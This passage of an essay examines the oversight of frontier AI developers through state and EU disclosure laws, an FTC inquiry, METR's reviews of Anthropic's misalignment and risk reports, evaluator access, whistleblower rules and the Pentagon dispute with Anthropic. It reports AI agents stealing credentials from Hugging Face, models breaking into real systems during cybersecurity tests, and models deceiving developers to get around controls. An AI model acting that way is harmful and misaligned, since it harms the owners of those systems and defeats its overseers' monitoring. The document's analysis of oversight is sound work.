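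The objection also depends on leaders judging for themselves how dangerous their rivals are, which is the weakness Yudkowsky's rule was designed to address. They may judge correctly, but they still have a reason to state beforehand how far ahead a rival would have to be, and what it would have to be doing, before they relaxed a safeguard.

A conditional promise could answer much of the objection. Two companies could each agree to stop a certain kind of training for as long as the other did, with outsiders checking both. Neither would lose ground to the other, though both might lose ground to a third company. Altman spoke to his staff about a joint pause along these lines, but his remarks bound nobody. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Lehane also concedes that AI which speeds up its own development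 "demands more than voluntary commitments".

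## Oversight by governments, evaluators and employees

Executives announced the pauses of 2026 and could have ended them at any time. Governments, outside evaluators and employees can sometimes make a company reveal what its leaders would rather keep private, but very few of them can stop a release.

### Disclosure laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025 (Goodwin, 2025). According to Mayer Brown, SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and to publish a report before they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to it.

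New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft.

| Law | What companies must disclose | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
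|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports to the public; incidents and summaries of internal risk to the state | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
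| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; a summary of training data to the public | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and three percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and, as a last resort, order it off the European market. SB 53 gives California no power to halt a release.

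Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another exempts false or misleading statements that a company makes in good faith, if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Executives who have convinced themselves that a risk is smaller than it is could try to use that exemption, though they would still have to show that the statement was reasonable.

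The law also has gaps in the areas where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. It keeps confidential the assessments companies make of models they use internally, and it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents stole credentials from Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the attack would not have fallen into that category. It might have fallen into another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls.

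So far the laws have mainly changed what companies write. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now has a compliance document separate from its voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complained that Anthropic's compliance document contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

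The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that Anthropic had backed SB 53 when that was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company can support regulation in general and still prefer a regulator with less power over it.

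### The Federal Trade Commission

A more forceful inquiry came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency with no special AI law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

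These demands give the FTC a legal power to compel answers, which Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee lack. The FTC is relying on its authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safety commitment and ignores it, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers. A public pledge would then have an outside enforcer, which Schelling thought a promise to oneself lacked. However, companies may respond by making their pledges vaguer, and the FTC's authority covers consumers, who may be a small share of the people a dangerous model could harm.

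### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Regulators who receive a company's safety documents still need someone who can tell whether the documents are accurate. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has become the best-known outside reviewer. In September 2026, its president told a Senate subcommittee about incidents involving AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

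One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, dealt with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report argued, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any that existed. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The previous report had rated it very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's guide to the document.

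Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change before publication.

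Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

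The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement, because a report of low risk should reassure people very little if the test would often miss a higher risk. As an invented example, suppose a reader starts out 80 percent confident that the risk is low, and thinks the company's methods would report "low" 95 percent of the time when that is true. If the methods would also report "low" 70 percent of the time when the risk is higher, the finding raises the reader's confidence only to 84 percent. If they would make that mistake 10 percent of the time, it raises the reader's confidence to 97 percent.

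METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

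Outside review can also improve the company's own work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth in August, while gathering transcripts for METR that its first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

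### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewers who see only a finished report have the same problem as directors who join a decision at the end. In September 2026, Amodei promised reviewers employee-like access to fix this, and he wants every frontier company to offer it. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article for a Ukrainian technology site, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can redact a few kinds of information,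 such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners have the legal power to stay without the bank's consent and to order it to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and it can only publish what it finds.

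On 5 November, METR published a more detailed assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such details could worsen the race. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a wider right than it had described in October. In the lightweight October review, Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing. The public could check much less of what METR learned in November, even though METR learned much more than it had in October.

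In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

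A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), thinks METR is the wrong organization for the job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He argues that an accountant with such connections would have to decline the audit.

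METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it would probably have been less critical if these ties had made it a mouthpiece for the company. It has also worked with Anthropic's competitors Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a later exercise at OpenAI found gaps in the company's monitoring, and that OpenAI says it has since fixed them.

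Gyges is more convincing about size and authority. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts, a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people each reading 200 a day would need about 30 years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude do it. Evaluators will also have to rely on automated searches, perhaps by the models they are assessing. Anthropic could also decline to renew its arrangement with METR if METR became too troublesome. Doing so would look bad, which gives METR some protection, but a law guaranteeing evaluators' access would give it much more.

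### Employees who speak out

Employees already have access to the drafts, failed tests and arguments that never reach a board. Whether they tell anyone depends on what they would risk by speaking up.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back the shares. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it released former employees from the promise. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance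 agreements had also barred criticism, and said it had removed the terms.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved legal conduct. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, support open criticism, and create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

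SB 53 provides some of the protections requested in the letter. According to ZwillGen, developers may not stop covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company endangers public health or safety, or has broken the law, from disclosing that information. But the statute covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from it. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but omits the letter's most contentious request, protection for employees who tell a reporter.

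According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), the law limits relief to court orders and attorneys' fees. An employee fired for speaking up might get the job back, but could not use this law to claim compensation for valuable shares they lost. The employees with the most to report are often senior, so they also tend to have the most stock.

Many employees therefore leave before they speak out. Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to invest too little in safety. Moves like his give evaluators the expertise they need to judge a company's claims, but also add to the personal ties that worry Gyges. Whistleblower protections do not help when staff do not recognize a danger, as seems to have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

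### Abuse by the state

Governments can also want control over AI for bad reasons, and officials could punish a careful company with powers created to restrain reckless ones. The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest example.

The Defense Department was using Claude on classified networks and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

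The government argued that a private company should not decide what the military may lawfully do. It also said that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation if the company thought someone had violated its limits. The first argument deserves serious consideration because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's executives, who wrote the limits and would have interpreted them. Anyone who distrusts leaders who judge their own claim to power has some reason to be uneasy when a chief executive sets terms for an elected government.

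But the department could have dealt with both worries by buying from someone else, as Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco pointed out when she blocked the designation and Trump's order on 26 March. She found that the government had probably broken the law, and called its conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" against a company that had criticized it in public. She wrote that no statute supported the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes an American company a potential saboteur.

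Her ruling for Anthropic was preliminary. The department had also relied on a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. On 8 April, within two weeks of her ruling, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. The judges thought that financial harm to one company weighed less than interfering with how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

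One reply to the objection is to divide the powers of oversight so that no official holds enough of them to take control. A safety regulator needs the power to demand evidence and delay a dangerous release, but not to choose a company's customers or punish it for refusing work. If courts can review a delay, evaluators can publish their own view of the evidence, and state attorneys general can act without the president's approval, an official who invents a safety problem has to convince several independent people. The dispute partly supports this reply, since a judge restrained the president and the defense secretary. It also shows why each body's independence matters. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which should make people more cautious about assuming that the agency's inquiry into AI companies is free from politics.

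Dividing oversight has drawbacks. Companies can look for the most lenient overseer or ask Congress to override the strict ones. Court cases also take time, and a company under pressure may give in before a ruling. Anthropic could afford to lose government contracts and fight in two courts at once. A smaller developer might have accepted the department's terms within days.
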